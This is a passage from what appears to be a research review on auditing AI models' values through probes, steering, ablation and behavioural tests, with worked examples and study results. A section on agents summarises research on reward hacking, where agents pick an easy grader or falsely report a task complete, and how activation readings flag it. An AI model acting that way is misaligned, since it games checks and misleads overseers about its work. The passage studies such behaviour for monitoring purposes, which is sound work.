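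Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (v/2 + n, v/2 + n), so half of the value signal remains in the number that the model uses. Projecting out the difference in means removes the signal completely, leaving (0, n). The probe's direction is also weaker for steering, because a step of length one raises the first number by only 0.71. When a probe can use thousands of numbers to cancel noise, the angle between the two directions can be much wider.

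*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports such a gap for probes that distinguish three kinds of failure in medical answers. The probe weights and the directions computed from contrasts classified about equally well, at 51.2 and 51.5 per cent, but their cosine similarities were only 0.23 to 0.54. An auditor who steers only with a probe's weights and sees no effect should therefore try the difference in means before concluding that the model does not use the value.

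### From abstract values to concrete decisions

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction carries over from general statements about a value to particular cases. It covered ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and patriotism, in six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The training texts were short reflections on general claims, such as that patriotism can unite diverse people. GPT-4o scored each word for its relevance to the value, and a linear probe learned to predict these scores from the activations.

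The researchers then applied the probes to written reasoning about a choice between two actions, and to stories, which can express a value without naming it. In one story, children spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, which shows curiosity. In all six models, a probe scored texts about its own value higher than texts about the others. The stories describe events while the training texts discuss ideas, so shared vocabulary is less likely to explain this result than if the two sets of texts were similar.

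To test steering, Zhang and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations while the model read a text. For stories, they measured the probability that the model called the event relevant to the value, and for decisions, the probability that it chose the option expressing the value. Steering towards the value raised both probabilities and steering away lowered them, so a probe's weights can sometimes steer well. When the text was an abstract discussion of the value, steering had no clear effect on whether the model called the text relevant.

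Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the model. A simpler explanation is that the models' judgments of the abstract passages had little room to change. The models already judged nearly all of these passages clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas the researchers had excluded such clear cases from the stories and decisions. Using borderline abstract passages would make the comparison fairer.

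The results for decisions are more useful to an auditor because they connect a direction found in general statements to what a model chooses. But the choices were hypothetical, and the evidence comes from comparing different steering strengths. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the shift is specific to the value.

### Reading and steering at different layers

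Zhang and colleagues successfully steered at or near the layers where their probes were most accurate, but this does not always work. Gilg and colleagues had to steer Gemma's task preferences nine layers before the best layer for reading them. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layers for reading and steering emotions, rather than values, in three models that process text, sound and images. At each layer, they measured how well a probe identified the emotion and how much adding an emotion's direction changed the tone of the model's writing.

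| Model | Number of layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 27 is Qwen's last. Steering there is unlikely to work because no later layer can process the change. The word for the intended emotion was typically among Qwen's 50 most likely next tokens by layer 23.

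Wang and colleagues put the gap in steering strength at about 26-fold, but that figure compares steering four layers at once with steering one. Comparing layer 18 alone with layer 27 alone gives a gap of about 7-fold. The correlations in the table are also positive, so layers that are better for reading tend to be better for steering, even though the best layers for each are far apart.

They conclude that the best steering layers fall in the same middle-to-late band in every model. Three models are weak evidence for this, especially as steering MiniCPM at four layers hardly changed its writing. *Steering the Language Axis* tested directions for the output language in seven models and found that the effective layers varied with the model, the pair of languages and which of the two it steered toward.

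*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) made a similar comparison for moral reasoning. Its probes predicted how much each step of a model's reasoning drew on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes did best at layer 63 of 81, while the largest estimated steering effect was at layer 6. In Qwen2.5-72B, the probes did best at layer 17 of 81, and the largest estimated steering effect was at layer 1.

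These estimates are weak evidence because Huang and colleagues didn't run the rest of the model. They added one fixed direction to stored activations and read the result with a probe. They call the figures an upper bound and base no causal claim on them. Reading also worked nearly as well at 26 of Llama's layers as at the best one.

The best layer for reading also depends on the method. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small neural network identified the answers to sequence problems with 91 per cent accuracy at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into token probabilities, could not identify them until about layer 20. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared the logit lens with steering in 72 combinations of model and task. In 10 of them, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer, and in 3 the lens could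 read the answer but steering failed. A trained probe might have read more, since the lens finds only information that is already in the form of output tokens. An auditor should therefore try steering at layers throughout the model, including those where reading failed.

### Steering beyond the normal range

A large enough steering vector moves activations to values they never reach on ordinary text, where the output may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of ability under strong steering to activations leaving their normal region.

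*Steering the Language Axis* shows that measuring only the targeted behaviour can be misleading. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92 per cent of 200 science questions correctly in English. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy to 80.5 per cent. Under strong steering, it produced Chinese every time but gave no valid answers. A value vector that puts compassion into every reply might do similar damage, so the auditor should also test the steered model on unrelated tasks.

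Steering with random directions of the same length helps to show whether any push of that size would have the same effect. In one setting, steering with the language direction made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, while a random direction made 2.7 per cent Chinese. This control does not show that the steered activations are normal, so the auditor also has to limit the strength of the push.

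Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for doing so, based on matched pairs of texts. They worked with individual components of a model, but the scale also suits a projection. Let the honest version of a story score $s_1$ on a direction and the dishonest version score $s_2$. If the auditor sets the honest story's score to $s$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{s - (s_1 + s_2)/2}{(s_1 - s_2)/2}$$

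A dose of 1 leaves the honest story's score unchanged, a dose of −1 changes it to the dishonest story's score, and a dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two. Doses from −1 to 1 keep the score within the range that the two stories produce naturally.

Ablation can fall well outside this range. If the honest story scores 4 and the dishonest story scores 2, the midpoint is 3. Projecting out the direction sets the score to 0, a dose of −3, so the intervention meant to remove honesty moves the score far below that of the dishonest story. Setting the score to 3 for both stories would erase the difference between them without leaving the normal range.

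### Effects through a side route

The direction in the opening example works because it includes something other than honesty. Matched texts help prevent that, but a direction can also act through a part of the network that ordinary texts never activate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a toy network that has three hidden numbers, (v, 0, v), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number tracks v but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

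The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves out the third number. A text with v = 1 has the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and a text with v = −1 has an output of −1. Copying the second text's score on this direction into the first text gives (0, −1, 1), whose output is −2 + 1 = −1. The intervention reproduces the second text's output exactly, but it does so by changing the second number, which never varies in normal operation.

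To check for this, the auditor removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeats the test. Here, both texts score 0 on the remaining direction, (0, 1, 0), so copying the score changes nothing. The paper acknowledges that its division of the toy network into real and illusory parts depends on the choice of axes. Other researchers have disputed the paper's interpretation of a case in a language model.

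*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general check. Tanyel and Ayvaz run the model on two texts and copy the entire activation at one place from the second run into the first, which shows how much the information there normally contributes. They then copy only the component along a direction. In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction to change the answer. Copying the component along it just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did.

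Copying a direction can change the output more than copying the whole activation does, even if the direction hasn't isolated sentiment especially well. Suppose the activations for two texts differ by (2, −1) and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1, but copying only the first number changes it by 2, because the second no longer offsets part of the change. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor should be suspicious of a direction that has a larger effect than the entire activation, particularly if the auditor trained it to change the output.

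An intervention can also damage a model's other abilities, and checking for this requires a different control. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, used probes to find attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, associated with honesty and other qualities. They suppressed the top 15 per cent of heads for each quality. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of honest answers fell from 0.61 to 0.14. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 0.41, so a large part of the fall could come from general damage to the model.

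In Llama3.2-3B, suppressing random heads as a control reduced the share of safe answers on one set of harmful requests from 0.59 to 0.24, while suppressing the heads identified for harmlessness reduced it only to 0.34. Ma and colleagues also tested the models on encyclopaedia and newspaper text and found no observable difference after suppressing the identified heads. This makes it less likely that the suppression damaged the models' general language ability, but the heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped, and suppressing one group often affected the other qualities.

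### When ablation changes little

A model may keep behaving as before because the ablation removed only one copy of the information. Gemma, for example, made almost all the same task choices without its preference vector. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an intervention should remove the target property completely and leave unrelated information alone. To check that the property is gone, the auditor fits a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe can still read the value, the model may be able to read it too.

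Elazar and colleagues checked the second requirement by giving BERT the correct labels for the property they had removed and retraining the final step. Word prediction accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so ablating grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

Later parts of a model can also counteract an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, the effect of another increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. The effects of steering can fade for similar reasons. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer disappeared within a few layers, while steering a range of layers changed the output.

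Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is opposition that was there all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Later components responded to these neurons roughly along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is what the later component contributes to the correct verdict, $\lambda$ is the dose, and $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Suppose the main neuron contributes $5\lambda$ and a later component contributes $1 - 3\lambda$. Normally $\lambda$ is 1, so they contribute 5 and −2, a total of 3. At a dose of 0, they contribute 0 and 1, a total of 1. Removing the neuron's contribution of 5 lowers the total by only 2, because the later component's contribution rises by 3.

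Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. That proportion may not hold for other components, because the researchers selected ones whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Lines fitted to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 well. A component that switched on only after damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

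An auditor who ablates a value direction and sees a small change should repeat the test at several strengths, keeping the activations within their natural range, and measure what later layers contribute each time. If those layers counteract the intervention, the model may depend on the direction much more than the change in its answers suggests.

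## How well internal readings predict what a model does

A reading can predict what a model does even if the model never uses the direction behind it. The model in the earlier example judges a narrator only by whether the story ends happily. If 90 per cent of honest stories end happily and 90 per cent of dishonest ones end badly, a reading of honesty predicts the model's verdict 90 per cent of the time. But it fails to predict the verdict on stories in which honest people are ruined. Conversely, a direction that the model does use may predict its behaviour poorly if many other things affect the outcome. To measure how well a reading predicts behaviour, the auditor has to take the reading before observing the behaviour, then compare the two.

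### A warning from word embeddings

Researchers studying social bias met this problem before there were chatbots. They called a measure of bias intrinsic if it used only the vectors inside a system, and extrinsic if it measured how well the finished application worked for different groups of people. Researchers who tried to remove bias from word embeddings assumed that lowering intrinsic bias would also lower extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

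Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word, it computes a score $s$, the word's average cosine similarity to a list of male words minus its average similarity to a list of female words. It then compares two groups of words, such as career words and family words:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{career}} - \bar{s}_{\text{family}}}{\text{standard deviation of all } s}$$

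Suppose two career words score 0.10 and 0.06 and two family words score −0.04 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.073, and the effect size is 0.14/0.073, or about 1.9.

The extrinsic measures came from two applications. One identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and is biased if it links "he" to a physician more reliably than "she". The other detects hate speech, and is biased if it works better on abuse aimed at one group than on abuse aimed at another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured each gap in precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected). They varied the bias in the embeddings by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the word vectors after training. They tested word2vec and fastText embeddings in English and Spanish.

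The correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic measures showed no consistent trend across the 32 combinations of intrinsic measure, extrinsic measure and algorithm. For pronouns, it was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. Bias against women in Spanish hate-speech detection showed no positive correlation. For recall on English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text.

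Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of measure had been aimed at different biases. One of the WEAT tests, for example, concerned mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned jobs. They took new word lists from each application's own test data and repeated the experiment in English with 45 embeddings. These are the rank correlations for gender bias, over both algorithms:

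| Words used in WEAT | Bias in resolving pronouns | Bias in detecting hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists matched to the application | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The mismatch therefore seems to explain the failure on pronouns but not the failure on hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a measure based on single words misses much of what the detector responds to. The pronoun task tests almost the same association between jobs and gender that WEAT measures. Most behavior that a values auditor cares about is probably more like the hate-speech case.

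Even the success on pronouns calls for some caution. Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to choose which words to alter when they made the embeddings more or less biased. With the original lists, the alterations may have barely affected the job words, which would have left little variation in pronoun bias to predict. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the application still performed noticeably worse on sentences that went against stereotypes.

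The evidence on language models is also mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes earlier conflicting results partly to mismatched measures. Using the same measures throughout, it finds that biases can carry over from a pretrained model to its prompted answers. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a correlation between changes in representations and behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers.

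Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found almost no connection between how strongly a model associated surnames with social status and how much it favoured some surnames in its decisions, with a correlation of 0.20 across eight recent models. The models first divided 100 points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, using matched profiles that differed only by surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions were practically the same for both.

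A correlation of 0.20 across eight models is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. Hardly any model favoured elite surnames, so there was little favouritism to predict. The Gemini result is more informative than the correlation, because an auditor who saw only the 62-point gap would have expected discrimination that didn't occur. Abdullah X measured the association from the models' answers rather than their activations, but an audit that reads activations makes the same inference from association to conduct.

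### What an AUROC measures

Studies of newer models often measure prediction by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of violations caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the auditor lowers the cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. If three violations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

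An alarm becomes less useful as violations become rarer, even though its AUROC stays the same. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85 and the scores of violations and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches half of the violations also flags about 7 per cent of harmless replies. If 10 replies in 1,000 are violations, the auditor catches 5 of them and gets about 70 false alarms.

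### Reading which of two values will win

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to read from activations which value a model puts first when two conflict, something the angles between directions do not show. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as one from a user who wants to knock down a wasp nest tonight without professional help. In most tests, a clause in the system prompt specified which value to put first, which in this example was either harmlessness or helpfulness. Another AI model, Kimi K2.6, then scored from 0 to 100 how well the reply preserved each value. The activation readings are meant to predict the difference between the two scores. A reply violates the clause if it favours the other value.

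For each pair of values, Che and Wu fitted a linear probe that predicts this difference from the activations, and scaled its weights to length one. They stacked the resulting directions and found the axis that best captures what they share. Finally, they gave each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$, called its loading, chosen so that the difference between two loadings matches how far that pair's direction extends along the shared axis. If $z$ is the activation's position on the axis, the reading for values $i$ and $j$ is

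$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,z$$

A positive result favours $i$. The loadings stay fixed, while $z$ changes with every request and reply.

This lets an auditor compute a reading for a pair of values that has no labels. Suppose the direction for harmlessness against helpfulness extends 0.5 along the axis, and the one for honesty against helpfulness extends 0.3. Loadings of 0.23 for harmlessness, 0.03 for honesty and −0.27 for helpfulness fit both. The difference for the unlabelled pair, harmlessness against honesty, is then 0.2. At $z = 2$ the reading is 0.4, so the model should favour harmlessness, and at $z = -2$ it should favour honesty.

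The composition matters less than one would expect from the formula. With a single axis and a single layer, every pair uses the same $z$, so the loadings affect the ranking of replies within a pair only through their sign, and the ranking otherwise depends on the axis.

Che and Wu tested composed readings on 9 to 12 held-out pairs in each of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. They computed it separately for each version of the clause, so a reading couldn't score well just by detecting which value the prompt favoured. But the readings used activations from the whole reply, so they identify what the model has just done rather than predict what it will do.

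### Where composition fails

Composed readings predicted nearly as well as probes fitted directly to a pair of values when the pair included helpfulness or autonomy. They did worse when both values protect someone, as with honesty and privacy. In all five models, the nine directions involving helpfulness or autonomy had cosines of 0.33 to 0.65 with the shared axis, while the protective pairs had absolute cosines of at most 0.32. The axis therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a reply gives users what they ask for or withholds something to protect someone. Most of the predictive signal in Qwen2.5-7B remained after Che and Wu removed a refusal direction, so the axis isn't simply a refusal detector.

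A wrong sign is worse than a weak signal, because it turns an AUROC of 0.93 into 0.07. Che and Wu first predicted how honesty would relate to privacy from ten pairs, in which privacy and fairness each appeared only once, and got the order backwards. When they resampled the requests, the sign was wrong 88 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 85 per cent in Mistral-7B. Adding six protective pairs helped. For fairness against privacy, the direction was almost at right angles to the axis in two models, so even the correct sign would give little information. An auditor can't tell which of these faults a composed reading has without at least some labels for the new pair.

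### Predicting before the reply begins

Che and Wu made forecasts from the activation at the last token of the prompt, using labels from the target pair to choose the layer and fit a coefficient on the shared axis. They compared these forecasts with those of a text classifier whose inputs were counts of words and word pairs in the request, plus which value the clause favoured. The table gives the average AUROC over three pairs when the system prompt contained an eleven-clause constitution.

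| Model | Activations, before the reply | Text, before the reply | Activations, full reply | Text, full reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.878 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.855 | 0.692 | 0.887 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.883 | 0.698 | 0.899 | 0.851 |

Results were similar with a single priority clause instead of a constitution. Across both settings, activations scored 0.79 to 0.88 before the reply, while text scored 0.68 to 0.70. Once the full reply was available, the activations' lead shrank from 0.11–0.19 to 0.03–0.09, so activations are most useful before the model replies.

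The early lead is partly due to a weak baseline. Predicting from only the value the clause favoured scored 0.69 to 0.72, so the word counts added almost nothing. A separate text encoder, or another language model asked to predict the reply, would be a harder test. Che and Wu also used the model's other replies to each prompt to estimate how often that prompt led to violations. This estimate predicted violations better than activations read before the reply. An auditor who can run a prompt several times may therefore not need to read the activations.

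The readings carried over to requests without any priority clause. With the same direction, layer and calibration, readings taken before the reply scored 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier scored 0.47 to 0.54, close to chance. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the activations can't simply be reflecting the clause.

All the labels came from Kimi K2.6, and no human checked them in the main experiments. When it judged 1,000 replies again under a second rubric, 98.6 per cent of the labels stayed the same. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that people would agree with its labels. Che and Wu also left out replies that did not clearly favour either value. For the six protective pairs, only 46 per cent of the Qwen replies were clear enough to count. Including near ties lowered the AUROC, and an auditor monitoring real conversations can't leave them out.

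### Steering with composed directions

Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B by fixing its activations at a chosen position along a direction. On a scale from −100 to 100, moving from the negative to the positive setting changed the judged difference between the two values by an average of 42.8 points for composed directions, 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself, and 3.2 for random directions. The effect had the intended sign for all eight pairs, but it was small for honesty against wellbeing.

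Steering was not very specific to the pair of values in conflict. When Che and Wu applied the direction for one conflict to another, the result shifted by more than 10 points the intended way in 86 per cent of 90 combinations. This fits a single broad axis between protecting and complying. Steering a model towards privacy may make it more cautious in general, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model represents privacy's priority separately. The tests cover one layer of one model, and the same AI judge scored them.

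### Persona vectors as forecasts

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as a difference in means between replies that show a trait and replies that don't, obtained automatically from a short description of the trait.

A persona vector can track what a system prompt asks for without predicting how the model behaves. *Neural Transparency* (2025) checks its persona scores against how strongly, on a five-point scale, a model had written each trait into system prompts. A good fit shows that the scores reflect the prompt's instructions, but not whether the model follows them.

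In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) computed a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B and had the model play simple economic games, some with a prompt encouraging generosity or selfishness. Generous prompts raised both the activations' projection onto the vector and the amounts the model gave. Selfish prompts produced about the same projections as no prompt, so the vector may not distinguish a selfish model from an ordinary one. Sun and Zhang averaged the activations over the reply, so this reading, too, was taken during the behavior rather than before it.

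The results for forgiveness depended heavily on how it was measured. Steering the model towards forgiveness led another AI model to rate its replies as more forgiving. But in a game where the other player had already betrayed its trust, steering made the model act less forgivingly. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. A reading that predicted the ratings well would therefore have mispredicted how much money the model sent.

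Lu and colleagues tested how well a reading taken before a harmful request predicts a model's reply. They used the Assistant Axis, the direction in a chat model's activations that separates its default character from other characters. They had models answer a harmless question in a role, recorded the projection of the activations onto this axis, and made a harmful request in the next turn. Across 2,750 different first turns, the projection had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies, so it accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful replies, while models far from it sometimes did and sometimes did not.

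*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts a model's behaviour in two steps. One network predicts the answer's activations from the prompt's activations. A probe trained on the activations of real answers then reads the behaviour from the predicted activations. This method predicted behaviour better than reading the prompt directly in all four groups of behaviours tested, though some of the gains were small.

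### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

An auditor might also hope to use a shift along a persona vector to predict how further training will change a model's behaviour. According to Lu and colleagues, the work on persona vectors showed that post-training can push a model's character along such directions. Measuring this shift is worthwhile only if it adds to what a few behavioural measurements already reveal, which can be a lot.

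Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions is at position 1. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.8, its predicted position for home repairs would be −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3, which corresponds to a rate of 62 per cent. For models left out of the fit, such predictions, made without access to activations, explained a median of 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 per cent for sycophancy.

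Forecasts from one trait to another are harder. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. The best predictor of these side effects was how the same training changed other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.58 for the changes seen when a system prompt brought out the trait, and about 0.35 for forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5. Some side effects were unexpected. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which an auditor who measured only the shift along a cooperation direction could easily miss.

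### What has to stay the same

Readings predict a model's behavior best when the model plays the same character it played when the auditor fitted the probe, as the tests on Gemma's task choices showed. The auditor has to test the probe's predictions again after any change that may affect the character.

The prompts should also resemble those used for fitting. Che and Wu's readings still predicted the model's behavior after the priority clause was removed, but the new requests came from the same authors and involved the same pairs of values. The readings have not been tested on real users' requests, in which the conflict is often less obvious.

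Finally, the labels should record the behavior the auditor wants to predict. If the auditor wants to predict how a model will divide money, the label should be the amount it gives, not another model's opinion of its explanation. Katô and Miyao's matched word lists made the same difference for pronouns.

### Agents and long tasks

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by exploiting how a task is scored. Their agents did household tasks in a text simulation, acting over many steps and seeing new information after each one. The researchers added temptations, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely reporting that the task was complete. At each step, they computed a reward-hacking score from the agent's activations and tried to predict the agent's next action.

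For Qwen agents, the score predicted bad actions in general with an AUROC of only 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation raised this to 0.667. The score predicted explicit cheating better, with an AUROC of 0.769, which the extra information didn't improve. Cheating followed only about 2.5 per cent of steps. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps caught 68 per cent of the cheating, but only about one flagged step in twelve was followed by cheating.

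Wilhelm and Kao trained one agent entirely on examples of reward hacking and another on an equal mix of hacking and benign examples. The first had the highest average score, but the second cheated more often. They suggest that a high score indicates a general tendency, which the agent acts on only if the situation offers an opportunity.

Other work predicts whether agents will fail at a task, which shows how reliable forecasts are over many steps, though it doesn't concern values. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) stops agents early when they seem likely to fail, and this was much more efficient with activations than with simple behavioural features. In one setting, the savings were 41.6 per cent with activations and 9.9 per cent without. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found early signals less reliable in long research tasks. Agents that ended with a correct answer were 15 percentage points more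 confident at the last step than over the first 70 per cent of the task, while agents that ended with a wrong answer were 6 points less confident. Much of the difference in confidence between the two groups therefore appeared only near the end.

Long reasoning causes a similar problem within a single answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before the reply to predict whether a model will solve a problem. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe predicted one measure of success with an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. The activations still contained some of the information, but no longer along a single direction.

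None of these agent studies reads a value such as honesty before a long task and then checks whether the agent acted on it throughout. Wilhelm and Kao come closest, but they predict only one step ahead. A reading at the start can't reflect an opportunity to cheat that the agent first encounters fifty steps later. To test longer forecasts, an auditor would have to record the reading and the available actions at every step, then compare forecasts made different numbers of steps ahead with what the agent did.

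## What behavioural tests show that internal readings do not, and the reverse

An auditor who checks an internal reading against a model's behaviour needs a reliable measure of that behaviour, but the usual measures have faults too. The most common measure is the questionnaire, many of whose items were written for people. Another is the forced choice, which Mazeika and colleagues used to fit utilities. Auditors can also collect real conversations and infer from the replies which values the model expressed.

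Some papers call questioning a model "value probing", although nobody fits a probe or reads any activations.

### How stable questionnaire answers are

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in this sense. It compares three ways of turning a model's output into an answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose the options are "A. Strongly agree" and "B. Strongly disagree", and the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" a probability of 0.05, and the remaining 0.35 to other openings, such as "As an AI".

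The token method compares only the probabilities of the option letters, here 0.60 for A (agreement) and 0.05 for B, so agreement gets 0.60/0.65, or 92 per cent. The sequence method scores each whole answer by its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If each answer has four tokens and the last three are almost certain once the letter is fixed, the geometric means are 0.60^(1/4) = 0.88 for A and 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47 for B, and agreement gets 0.88/(0.88 + 0.47), or 65 per cent. The text method samples complete replies and counts them. If six of ten replies choose A, one chooses B and three choose neither, the method splits those three equally between the options, and agreement gets 75 per cent.

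So one model's rate of agreement with a single statement can be 92, 65 or 75 per cent even when the question stays the same. Shen and colleagues changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answers. They took 206 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked more than 129,000 people about subjects such as family, religion and trust. They put the questions to models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One version of the prompt was plain, another began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and a third gave an example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the option labels and replaced the letters with other symbols, such as numbers.

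With every method, the models often changed their preferred answer. Larger models did so less often, and models that were sensitive to the wording also tended to be sensitive to the labels. Some causes were trivial. For example, many models treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one, and reading the wrong token could change the answer to more than half of the questions.

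The sequence method was the most stable overall. Part of that stability may be an artefact, because averaging over several tokens flattens the distribution, and a flatter distribution can vary less. In the example, averaging turned 92 per cent into 65. Shen and colleagues make the related point that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but measure nothing.

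They therefore also tested whether the answers help predict what a model would favour in a concrete situation. In one scenario, written for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in. The two possible actions were to start preparing a room or to suggest an assisted living facility nearby. GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios, and the models rated each action separately. The correlation between the weight a model put on a value and its rating of the matching action was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. It reached about 0.4 for two of the Qwen models with the text method, and was absent or negative for some smaller models.

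A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. Measurement noise must explain some of the weakness, because it lowers any correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't noise. Shen and colleagues averaged over prompts and labels to reduce noise, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

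The same formula applies when an auditor uses a questionnaire to validate an internal reading. If the reading has a reliability of 0.8 and the questionnaire 0.5, even a perfect relationship between what they measure would produce a correlation of only √0.4, or about 0.63. A correlation of 0.5 therefore isn't enough reason to discard the reading. The auditor can estimate the questionnaire's reliability by correlating its scores under two different wordings, which takes little effort.

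The choice of method can determine whether a model seems to adapt to its user. When Shen and colleagues added a persona from one of six countries to the prompt, answers generally moved closer to that country's survey results. The shift was largest when they read token probabilities. When they sampled text instead, several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, showed little change.

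### Values in real conversations

Questionnaires also use situations that someone chose in advance. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied what people were already asking Claude, Anthropic's chat model. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgement rather than mainly facts.

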